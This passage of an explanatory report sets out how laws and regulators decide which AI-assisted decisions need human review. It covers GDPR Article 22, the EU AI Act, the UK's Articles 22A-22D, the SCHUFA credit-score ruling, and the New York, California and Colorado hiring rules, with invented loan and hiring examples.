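# How organizations decide which AI-assisted decisions need a human reviewer

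## What a rule requiring human review consists of

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first, whom to interview and who qualifies for a benefit. Some AI outputs take effect without anyone checking them, some wait until a person has checked them, and some reach a person only if somebody complains. Human review means a person examines an AI output and can change it, before or after it takes effect.

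Laws, agencies and companies all set rules requiring human review. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The deployer, the organization that uses an AI system, does most of the daily review work, rather than the developer that built it.

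The AI Act's provisions on review are law, but deployers do not have to comply with them yet. Amendments postponed many of the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates for deployers as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

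### The four parts

A review rule has four parts: a trigger (the condition that makes review mandatory), a reviewer, a timing and a record. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives nearly the same list as evidence of oversight that a company could show an inspector: a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that calls for intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened. Companies tend to offer an organizational chart instead, which doesn't prove any of these things.

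The AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification have all four parts. These systems identify people by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The trigger is the type of system, the reviewers are at least two qualified people, and the review comes before any action. For the record, *Article 26*, in the same edition, requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The trigger excludes uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate, although these are among the uses where a false match can harm a person most.

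Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. Data protection authorities have gone into more detail. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), recommends judging a reviewer's part in a decision by aspects such as authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, wrote a self-assessment list for them, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Its items on training include exercises based on the system's known failures and instruction about trusting the system too much. Under the checklist, the reviewer's task description should state that the reviewer may override the system, and anyone who suspects a systemic fault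 should be able to halt the system without fear of reprisal. Because a reviewer with authority but no time is a weak safeguard, the checklist also calls for a maximum workload for each shift.

A rule can give reviewers the power to override an algorithm, but working conditions and managers can keep them from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use it. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

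The record is the part that organizations most easily leave incomplete. The logs that Article 26 covers are those the system generates automatically. Such a log might show that the system recommended a refusal at 10:42 and that somebody pressed "confirm" at 10:43, but not whether that person opened the file. The EDPS checklist adds an entry for every override and a trail from each decision back to its grounds. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that companies also record the reviewer's reasons and use the results of appeals in their monitoring. With such a record, an organization can calculate its override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. DLA Piper points out that a rate near zero may mean that the system performs very well or that its reviewers rely on it too much.

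### Three timings and one loan refusal

Timing determines how much harm a review can still prevent. Guidance documents usually describe this timing in terms of a loop, but they use different vocabulary. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, summarized in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "human-in-the-loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and acknowledge that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the phrase more strictly, to mean that a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it. It describes a person who watches the system in real time as "on the loop". *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes a similar role as "over the loop", in which a supervisor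 is ready to take over when the AI meets something unexpected, like a driver following GPS directions.

The terms "approval before each decision", "monitoring with power to stop" and "review after a complaint" are simpler than the metaphor. An invented case shows how they differ. A woman applies for a loan of €5,000. She changed banks three months ago, so the lender's AI system finds only three months of salary payments in her account, classes her income as unstable and recommends refusal. The pay slips in her file show five years with the same employer.

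If the lender requires approval before each decision, a loan officer receives the application, the system's recommendation and the pay slips before the lender replies. An officer who reads the pay slips will correct the error, and the applicant gets her loan without learning about the mistake. The officer has to spend time on every application, including the many that the system got right.

With monitoring, the system sends the refusal within seconds. A supervisor watches figures for all applications, such as the share refused each hour, and can stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a safe halt. One mistaken refusal will not noticeably change the overall figures. If a software update makes the system refuse nearly everyone who has recently changed banks, the supervisor may well notice, and stopping the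 system then protects later applicants. But the woman's refusal stands unless the lender reviews past cases.

Review after a complaint also lets the refusal go out automatically, but gives the applicant a way to reach a person. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) now guarantees this for consumer loans. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must inform her of a refusal without delay, and tell her that the assessment was automated and how she can contest it. It must also document the financial information behind its assessment. The European Commission's *Consumer Protection in Financial Services* gives 20 November 2026 as the date these rules began to apply. In France, a decree of August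 2026 strengthened the traceability of that assessment, according to the government's guide for borrowers, Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025).

So the woman sends a letter pointing to her pay slips, an officer reassesses the file, and the loan arrives some weeks late. To get this review, she has to read the notice, suspect a mistake and find the time to write. Another applicant with the same history who assumes the bank is right will stay refused, and the lender will have no complaint to learn from. A lender can combine the timings, for instance by requiring approval for large loans and offering review on request for the rest.

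### Risk and liability

An organization may want a person to check a decision that could hurt someone or get the organization into legal trouble. These two risks often coincide, but they are distinct.

Risk is the probability of a wrong decision combined with how severe and how reversible its harm is. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Reversibility also matters because a review after a complaint can repair only harm that can still be undone. Probability alone is misleading because rare errors can do more harm overall than frequent ones. For example, a system that errs in 2% of cases, at a cost of €50 to the person each time, does €1 of expected harm per case. One that errs in 0.1% of cases, at a cost of €20,000 each time, does €20. The PDPC guide applies similar reasoning to online product recommendations.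 A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the guide suggests that a company could make these recommendations without human involvement.

Liability is the legal responsibility, and the cost, that a person or organization bears when a decision causes harm or breaks a rule. A decision can cause grave harm without creating liability. Suppose a charity uses an AI system to rank requests to its hardship fund. The system misreads a family's rent arrears and ranks the family last, and the family loses its home. If the country's law gives nobody a claim to a discretionary grant or to a second look at the ranking, the family has no one to sue. A charity that reviewed only its legally exposed decisions would never have checked this one.

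The opposite also happens, although this example involved no AI. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a trading company €195,000 for missing the deadline to respond to recipients of its postal advertising who had exercised their data protection rights. This had happened in several cases over a long period. A late answer about an advertising letter does the recipient little harm. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), which announced that fine, also reports a €492,000 fine for a financial company whose automated system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. According to the commissioner, the company had failed to give those customers an adequate explanation when they asked for one. A firm looking only at that penalty might reasonably spend its money on better explanations and leave the refusals as they were.

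### How a review can take place and still miss the error

A reviewer may still miss errors because of automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the loan officer reads the pay slips, sees five years of steady income, and still goes along with the refusal. Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less because it is usually right. After months of sound recommendations, the officer no longer opens the pay slips. The EDPS describes this decline in vigilance as well documented, and experiments have measured it.

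Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without examining them enough to find errors. It may follow from bias or complacency, but it can also be a sensible response to a badly designed job. An officer whose manager allows thirty seconds per file will approve without reading, even if the officer distrusts the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Training about bias would have done little to improve their reviews while the targets stayed the same.

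### Why organizations need criteria

Many organizations have to choose which cases to review because they have too many for a person to examine them all. Reviewing 10,000 cases a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer works about 150 hours a month, the organization needs seven reviewers who do nothing else. Having two people check every case doubles the time to 2,000 hours. A single one-minute review of each case would take 167 hours in total, but most reviewers would then be rubber-stamping.

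Sampling is one way to reduce the work. The EDPS checklist mentions a tenth of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, which here would mean 1,000 cases and 100 hours. But a random sample contains errors only in proportion to its size, so if 2% of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the sample will include about 20 of the 200 errors. As the EDPS notes, sampling also usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may have no remedy.

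With a good trigger, reviewers see more errors in the same hours than they would in a random sample. If a feature such as an unusual employment history picks out 1,000 cases that contain 120 of the 200 errors, reviewers who spend the 100 hours on those cases will see six times as many errors as they would in the random sample. They can also see fewer than they would by chance if the trigger is bad. An organization choosing a trigger is therefore guessing where the errors are and which of them matter. It is also assuming that errors are fairly few, because the EDPS takes the view that a system needing frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be in production.

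The triggers in use fall into six groups, and a single rule may combine several of them.

| Trigger | A person must review when | In the case of a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | the decision belongs to a listed class, such as credit or hiring | every loan decision |
| Influence of the AI | the AI output largely settles the result | loans where the score outweighs everything else |
| Risk score | a scored assessment of the system or the case passes a set level | all loans, if the lender's own scoring rates the system as high-risk |
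| Adverse decision | the answer refuses, ends or reduces something a person wants or has | refusals only |
| Confidence or track record | the model is unsure, or has often been wrong on similar cases | applicants with unusual income histories |
| Cost of a mistake | an error would be expensive or hard to undo | loans above €50,000 |

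## Rules that depend on the kind of decision

The oldest way to require human review is to list the decisions that are too serious to leave to a machine. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. In 1995 the EU's first data protection directive gave people a right against certain fully automated decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that provision in 2018. Some legislators still write such rules in a single line. Under a law Virginia passed in 2025, AI cannot make critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*.

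A rule that short doesn't specify which decisions are critical or what the human has to do. European lawmakers and courts have worked on both problems for about thirty years.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a case meets three conditions, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision. It must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). It must also have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention.

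Because of the word "solely", the second condition fails and Article 22 no longer applies if a person has meaningful involvement in the decision. Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone sit at a screen just to press "confirm".

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the end of a contract or the loss of a benefit. The change can be small. An automatically issued €30 parking fine has a legal effect because the driver now owes €30. The phrase "similarly significant" extends the rule to decisions that don't change a person's legal position but still affect them severely, such as refusing a loan that the applicant had no right to. Somebody has to judge how severe these effects are, and the GDPR sets no numerical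 threshold.

Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organization may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects national laws that authorize full automation to provide the same minimum. Fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

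Article 22 requires a person to take part before the decision unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the system may decide alone, and a person gets involved only if the applicant asks. A lender that wants to automate decisions this way has to argue that full automation is necessary for the loan contract, which is not obvious if an employee could read the same file in ten minutes.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, draws a related distinction between human review as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and human review as a task that data protection law requires. An authority that confuses the two might cite its complaints desk as evidence that its decisions are not solely automated.

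### When a credit score is the decision

Many decisions involve more than one organization. For example, a credit agency calculates a score and sends it to a bank, where an employee signs the refusal. Until December 2023, the agency could say that it had not made any decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether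 producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read the first of the three conditions, that there be a decision, broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which satisfied the second. For the third, that the decision significantly affect the applicant, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A score with that much weight meets the condition even if someone at the bank formally issues the refusal.

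The court also considered that OQ might be unable to get an explanation of her score if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if a loan officer at the bank nearly always follows it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* concludes that data providers now have to comply even in some cases where automated processing is only part of the decision. The judgment sets no threshold for how much a bank must rely on the score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores draws strongly on it, and one that refuses 30 probably doesn't, but the cases in between are unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took its description of how banks behave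 from the German court. An agency in another dispute could bring different evidence about its own clients.

SCHUFA might still qualify for an exception if Germany's data protection act validly authorizes scoring. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, according to the press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the act regulates the use of scores but not their production.

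The ruling also requires the agency that calculates the score to offer human intervention. An employee there can correct a wrong entry about an unpaid debt but will not have the pay slips that the applicant sent to her bank, so the agency's review will miss some errors.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested that the government consider extending the article to partly automated decisions, because AI often heavily influences a decision even when a human takes part (HSF Kramer, *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies*, 2021). Parliament instead narrowed the restrictions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Most of the Act's main data protection provisions were in force by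 February 2026, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) no longer generally prohibits an organization from letting a machine take a significant decision using ordinary personal data. The organization does not have to show contractual necessity, legal authorization or explicit consent. It still needs one of the usual lawful grounds for processing data, but it cannot use "recognised legitimate interests", a ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime. As safeguards, Article 22C requires it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK law has therefore moved human review from before the decision to after it in most cases.

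The old, strict limits still apply to sensitive data. Article 22B restricts any significant decision based "entirely or partly" on such data, so a single field about an applicant's health is enough to bring a decision under the stricter rule. The organization then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law.

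Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The article does not mention the reviewer's time, competence or authority. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations specifying which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement and which decisions count as similarly significant. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations, but changing which decisions trigger the rules no longer requires a new Act.

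Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to delete the whole clause from the bill, arguing that it would allow more decisions with significant effects to be made without human oversight. He expected weaker safeguards for data such as postcode, nationality and sex, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. A postcode can reveal a good deal about income and ethnicity, but a system that uses it stays under the lighter rule unless it also processes sensitive data.

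Open Rights Group's *ADM joint letter* (2024) warned that the bill would leave people unable to challenge decisions like those made in 2020, when an algorithm assigned A-level grades to students in England who could not sit their exams. That seems too strong for the text Parliament passed, since Article 22C includes a right to contest. But the students would have had to use that right after receiving their grades, with university places already at stake. Individual complaints would also have been a slow remedy, because about 40% of students had received lower grades than their teachers predicted, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

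In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the criticism. Computer Weekly reported that one witness, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had said the Act "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee also wants clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions, and considers the presence of a "human in the loop" alone insufficient, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

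The committee expects a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. These expectations are not law. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations to the government among the committee's 59 numbered findings. The deadline for a response passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

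### How supervisors judge whether involvement is real

Both the EU and UK rules depend on whether a person was really involved, so data protection supervisors have had to explain how to judge this. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* counts a person as involved only if they can really influence the outcome before it takes effect and have enough authority, freedom and skill to change it. Someone who passes on the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. Specialists who helped design a scoring model do not count either, because they did their work before anyone applied.

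The ICO illustrates this with a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every score and answer and has been trained to review them all, but in practice reviews the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate. If 300 people apply and the manager properly considers 60, the employer may have taken 240 solely automated decisions and 60 human ones in the same recruitment round.

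The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Keystone Law (2026). Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw suggested that managers often did not look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates. Thirty employers are too few to show how widespread the practice is, but the ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely.

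The ICO says employers can either involve a human meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that their decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton.

The EDPS suggests a stricter starting point. It wants deployers to presume that a system is operating autonomously when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that Durham's police force deployed in 2017 to class suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

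To find out whether reviewers are doing their job, supervisors recommend several checks beyond training, authority and a manageable workload:

- The EDPS checklist includes planting faulty cases among the real ones, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.
- Reviewers should sometimes decide cases without the system, which shows whether they can still form a judgment of their own.
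- For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings, more than one person should check independently. The organization should record how often these reviewers disagree with each other and have a procedure for breaking ties.
- ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. It also calls for a way to reopen decisions if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable, and for checks on reviews that the organization has outsourced.

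Planted errors are the most informative of these checks because they measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. A reviewer can have plenty of time, training and authority and still approve everything. But neither supervisor sets a pass mark, so an organization whose reviewers find 60% of planted errors still has to argue about whether that makes their involvement meaningful. The EDPS also says that its checklist is a self-assessment aid, not a formal test of compliance.

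### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended use, before it has decided anything, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what happened in a particular decision, including what the reviewer did. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Act has a separate rule for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

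A system can stay on the high-risk list even when a human reviews its output. If a recruiter carefully reads every application alongside an AI ranking, the decision falls outside Article 22, but the ranking system is still high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or don't materially influence the decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most tools that score applicants don't qualify.

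Systems on the list must have human oversight, but this doesn't mean a person must review each case. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to DLA Piper's summary, the people in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its outputs, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system, and they should remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. A university could meet these duties with staff who monitor an admissions system and step in when something looks wrong, without anyone reading each rejected application.

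The exception is the two-person check described earlier for remote biometric matches. This is the only case where Article 14 sets a number of reviewers, and it requires them to check each individual match.

Classification under the Act depends on intended use, so a general-purpose assistant that can both rank job applicants and write emails is hard to classify. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, draft guidance treats such systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its technical documents, marketing and contracts. This gives providers a reason to prohibit those uses in those documents, but a manager can still paste CVs into the assistant and ask it to rank them.

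These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, Article 22 remains the main general rule in the EU on human involvement in automated decisions.

### Platform workers and borrowers

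Two sector rules took effect in the meantime. Both cover a narrower class of decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR and omit its most contested word, "solely".

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and a courier's rights depend on that national text. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This applies even if the worker consents or automating the decision is necessary for the contract. Uber drivers in the Netherlands had already used the GDPR to challenge such decisions, as Open Rights Group mentions, but they had to argue about how automated the decisions were.

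For other decisions that a system makes or supports, the worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform also has to evaluate, at least every two years, how its systems' individual decisions affect the people who work through it. The staff who do the evaluation must have the authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal for overriding it.

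The new Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, gives borrowers the explanation and review described earlier for the €5,000 loan. These rights apply whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing. A borrower therefore doesn't need to prove that the loan officer merely followed the score, which would be difficult for someone who sees only the refusal letter. The drawback is that the lender has to offer the same review even when a careful officer spent an hour on the applicant's file.

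### What the lists miss and what they catch

The two general EU rules cover the same subject but overlap less than you might expect. The examples below are invented, and the last column is based on Annex III as adopted in 2024.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| A phone company refuses a contract because of a credit score | Inside, if the score largely settles the answer | Inside, as an assessment of creditworthiness |
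| A recruiter reads every application alongside an AI ranking | Outside, because a person is meaningfully involved | Inside, as recruitment |
| An insurer's system refuses car insurance to a taxi driver | Inside, if the effect is significant | Outside, because the insurance entry names only life and health |
| A bank's fraud system freezes a customer's account | Inside, unless a person decides; an exception may apply | Outside, because the credit entry excludes fraud detection |
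| A landlord reads every file alongside an AI ranking of tenants' references | Outside, because a person is meaningfully involved | Outside, because private renting is not on the list |

The frozen account and the rented flat are the worrying cases. Someone who cannot pay rent because a fraud system froze their account may suffer more than someone refused a loan, yet only the loan is on the AI Act's list. The tenant in the second case is worse off, because Article 22 no longer protects them if the landlord honestly reads the file, even if the ranking was wrong and the landlord believed it.

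Both rules also apply to one decision or one system at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a delivery app's system gives a courier slightly worse jobs than it gives her colleagues, costing her €3 a day. No single job offer affects her significantly, but over 220 working days she loses €660. The Platform Work Directive's periodic evaluation might detect this, but no equivalent evaluation covers a shopper or tenant in a similar position.

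These rules also cover small decisions. In a case that the CJEU decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how the dispute went from the Austrian data protection authority to the CJEU. The customer's credit score was in fact good, and whatever produced the refusal could also have affected her next application for a flat or a mortgage, so the contract's low price was a poor measure of the harm the error could do.

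A list is practical because a company can check in advance whether it is covered, and an inspector can check too, without knowing how accurate the system is. Ignoring accuracy is also the list's main weakness as a measure of risk. A credit system that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten falls into the same class as one that wrongly refuses one in ten thousand. A lender whose loan decisions need oversight under the list must still find out which of them are likely to be wrong.

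## Hiring rules that depend on how much the AI influenced the decision

The EU's lists start with the subject of a decision. The main US rules on AI in hiring also specify a subject, employment, but the duties they impose also depend on how much the AI's output influenced the decision. Two employers with the same ranking software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use the ranking.

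The condition makes sense as a guide to risk. A mistaken score does little harm if a recruiter reads 50 applications carefully and glances at the scores afterwards, but if she rejects everyone under 60 points without opening a file, somebody may miss out on a job because of it. However, software can log when she opened the ranking but not whether it changed her mind, so each law relies on something easier to observe.

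### Three thresholds

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment. If an employer combines an AI score with an interview and a work sample, the law applies when the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not when each counts for a third.

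An employer using such a tool needs an independent audit, no more than a year old, that compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. It doesn't have to offer candidates a human review of their applications. An audit may show that a tool selects women less often than men, but it doesn't correct errors in individual applications, such as a misread CV.

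California sets a higher threshold. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which apply from 1 January 2027, cover systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information about the applicant, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. An employer can stay outside the regulations by having someone do this for every applicant.

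The California regulations also apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. A business is covered if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

Colorado has the lowest threshold and no minimum size. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as hiring. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than negligible) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's and asked Colorado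 to tighten it through rules.

The same hiring decision can fall under one of these rules but not the others. For example, two interviewers might each award a finalist up to 45 points, and an AI assessment might add up to 10. One finalist gets 68 points from the interviewers and 4 from the tool. The other gets 66 and 8, and wins by 74 to 72, but would have lost without the tool. New York's law doesn't apply, because each interviewer's marks carry more weight than the tool's. California's regulations don't apply either if the interviewers analysed everything and had the authority to decide. Colorado's Act applies because the tool's output was a factor in the decision and changed the outcome.

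### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

A rejected applicant can rarely prove that a score affected the decision, because she doesn't know what the recruiter read. Colorado's legislature therefore allowed the attorney general to adopt rules with presumptions, which shift the burden of proof to the employer.

Colorado's attorney general proposed a first draft of the rules in August 2026. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the draft presumed influence if an output such as a rank or score concerned the applicant, if the decision-maker reviewed it or saw only data that it had screened, and if it was consistent with the final outcome. The draft also proposed two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, they differed mainly in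 how hard they made it to show independent human judgment. The October draft kept the one that Byte Back had judged easier for employers to satisfy.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an AI output materially influenced a hiring decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

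To rebut Colorado's presumption, the employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. This can include evidence that she independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the time reasonably necessary to do so. Her authority to conduct her own review, her knowledge of the subject and a decision that went against the output also count. A recruiter with full authority but only four seconds per file would struggle to meet this standard. Neither California's three-part test nor the UK's new Article 22A mentions time.

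In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft because it still treated agreement between the tool and the outcome as a sign of influence. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation. It also argued that the rule would penalize accuracy, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption.

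The arithmetic supports the Chamber on this point. If a tool and a recruiter each independently reject 80% of applicants, they will still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If both are good at spotting suitable candidates, they will agree more often, still without either influencing the other.

In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer saw the output, and disagreeing with the output is one way to rebut it. This seems to meet the statistical objection, although it also extends the presumption to recruiters who saw a score and ignored it. Crenshaw also argued that the presumption would remove the incentive to have people review decisions. This argument is less convincing, because an employer can use careful review to rebut the presumption if someone records it. The Act requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records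 they need to demonstrate compliance.

The quoted wording also suggests an easy precaution. A recruiter could write down her own assessment before the software shows her the score. If that assessment is final, the presumption shouldn't arise, because she hasn't reviewed the output before or during the decision. If the employer lets her change her mind afterwards, it would lose this advantage but would at least have a record of how often the score changed the result.

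### Tools that fall outside the Act

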